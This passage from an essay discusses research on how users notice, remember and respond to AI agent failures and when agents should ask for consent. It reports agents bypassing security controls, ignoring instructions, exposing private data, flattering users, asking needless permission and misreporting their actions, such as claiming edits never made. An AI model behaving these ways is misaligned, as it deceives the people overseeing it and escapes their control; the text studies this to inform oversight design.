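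Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, give reasons to doubt this. They used 163,487 Reddit posts to compile a list of 23 ways agents depart from what users expect, then asked 73 experienced users to rate short descriptions of these failures. Users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious failures and asking for unnecessary permission among the least serious.

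These are only the participants' opinions about whether they would notice a failure, since nobody tested whether they would catch a real one. They may even understate the problem. Only 1 of 14 people said an agent had ever exposed their private information, but it may have happened to others without their knowledge.

People also forget failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall one unprompted, only about half described a specific case, and together they named 14 of the 23 types. After reading a description of an agent that flatters or apologises too much, 13 of 16 people said they had experienced it, though none had mentioned it before. Reviewers who only ask users "Has anything gone wrong?" will therefore miss many failures. They should go through a list of concrete cases, then ask an open question.

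Participants did adjust after failures, most often by rewriting their instructions. But ignored instructions made up 13% of the failures in the Reddit posts, second only to agents that keep running without making progress. The share of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell between January 2025 and June 2026. Changing permissions is safer if the software enforces them, but people who had experienced a failure suggested this less often than people who had only imagined one.

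People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the damage is manageable. But the study recruited frequent users of agents, so it probably missed anyone who gave up on them after a disaster. A regulator who consults only the people still using a setting at the end of a trial would likewise miss those who had abandoned it.

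Two other studies suggest a gap between what people say they want from agents and how they use them. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health matters, and often wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final decision. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, observed 73 students doing sixteen tasks on a website, where about two thirds of them could use an AI assistant. The students showed no significant tendency to avoid delegating riskier tasks, such as deleting a user, and differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant.

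The students had little to lose, because the website existed only for the experiment, and they might well be more careful with their own bank accounts. A sample of this size could also miss a moderate effect. Still, designers can't assume that people will tighten an agent's settings just because a task is dangerous.

An agent's own reports can't replace monitoring either. In about 10% of the failures reported on Reddit, the agent had misreported its actions, for instance by claiming to have updated a file that it hadn't touched. Mittal and colleagues recommend giving users a trial run that shows what the agent is going to do, and then, after it acts, evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots. The trial run is an outcome display for a single task, and would catch a misunderstanding before it causes harm.

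### When people stop reading the requests

A provisional choice requires people to decide more than once, and they may stop paying attention. Critics of dynamic consent call this consent fatigue. They argue that if a biobank asks donors about every new study, donors will eventually agree without much thought, and their consent will mean less than a single careful decision at the start.

Kaye and colleagues reply that nobody has to answer every request. A donor can give broad consent, turn off the updates and come back later if she wants to be more involved. This works well for biobanks because a committee still examines the studies she ignores. A user who turns off an agent's requests usually has no such committee, so this approach works for her only if someone else has limited what the agent can do.

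One can estimate when a request is worth making. Suppose an unwanted payment is 50 times as bad as a needless question, $p$ is the chance that the user would object to a payment, and $a$ is the share of requests that she actually reads. Asking is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{1}{1+50a}.$$

If she reads every request, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an objection is above about 2%. If she reads only one in five, the threshold rises to about 9%, because most questions go unread and prevent nothing. An agent that keeps asking at 2% will probably make her even less attentive. It would be better to ask only about the few actions that are hard to undo and let her reverse the rest afterwards.

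Rooney and Foley draw a lesson from studies in which psychologists interview the same people repeatedly over months or years. In one study, 14 participants each gave three or four interviews over 18 months, and nobody could know at the outset what the analysis would reveal. People who join such studies are typically eager to start and don't want to hear the details. The researchers therefore have to keep asking themselves whether each new use of the material is fair to the participants, rather than rely on the signed consent forms. Similarly, when a company's agent does something its users didn't foresee, the company should first consider whether they would object, and stop if they probably would, instead of sending them another consent form.

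Regulators can also wear people out by consulting them too often. If a panel on the harms of errors met every month, only enthusiasts would keep coming. It could meet when a trial period ends, and before then only if a trigger goes off or someone reports a harm that wasn't on the list.
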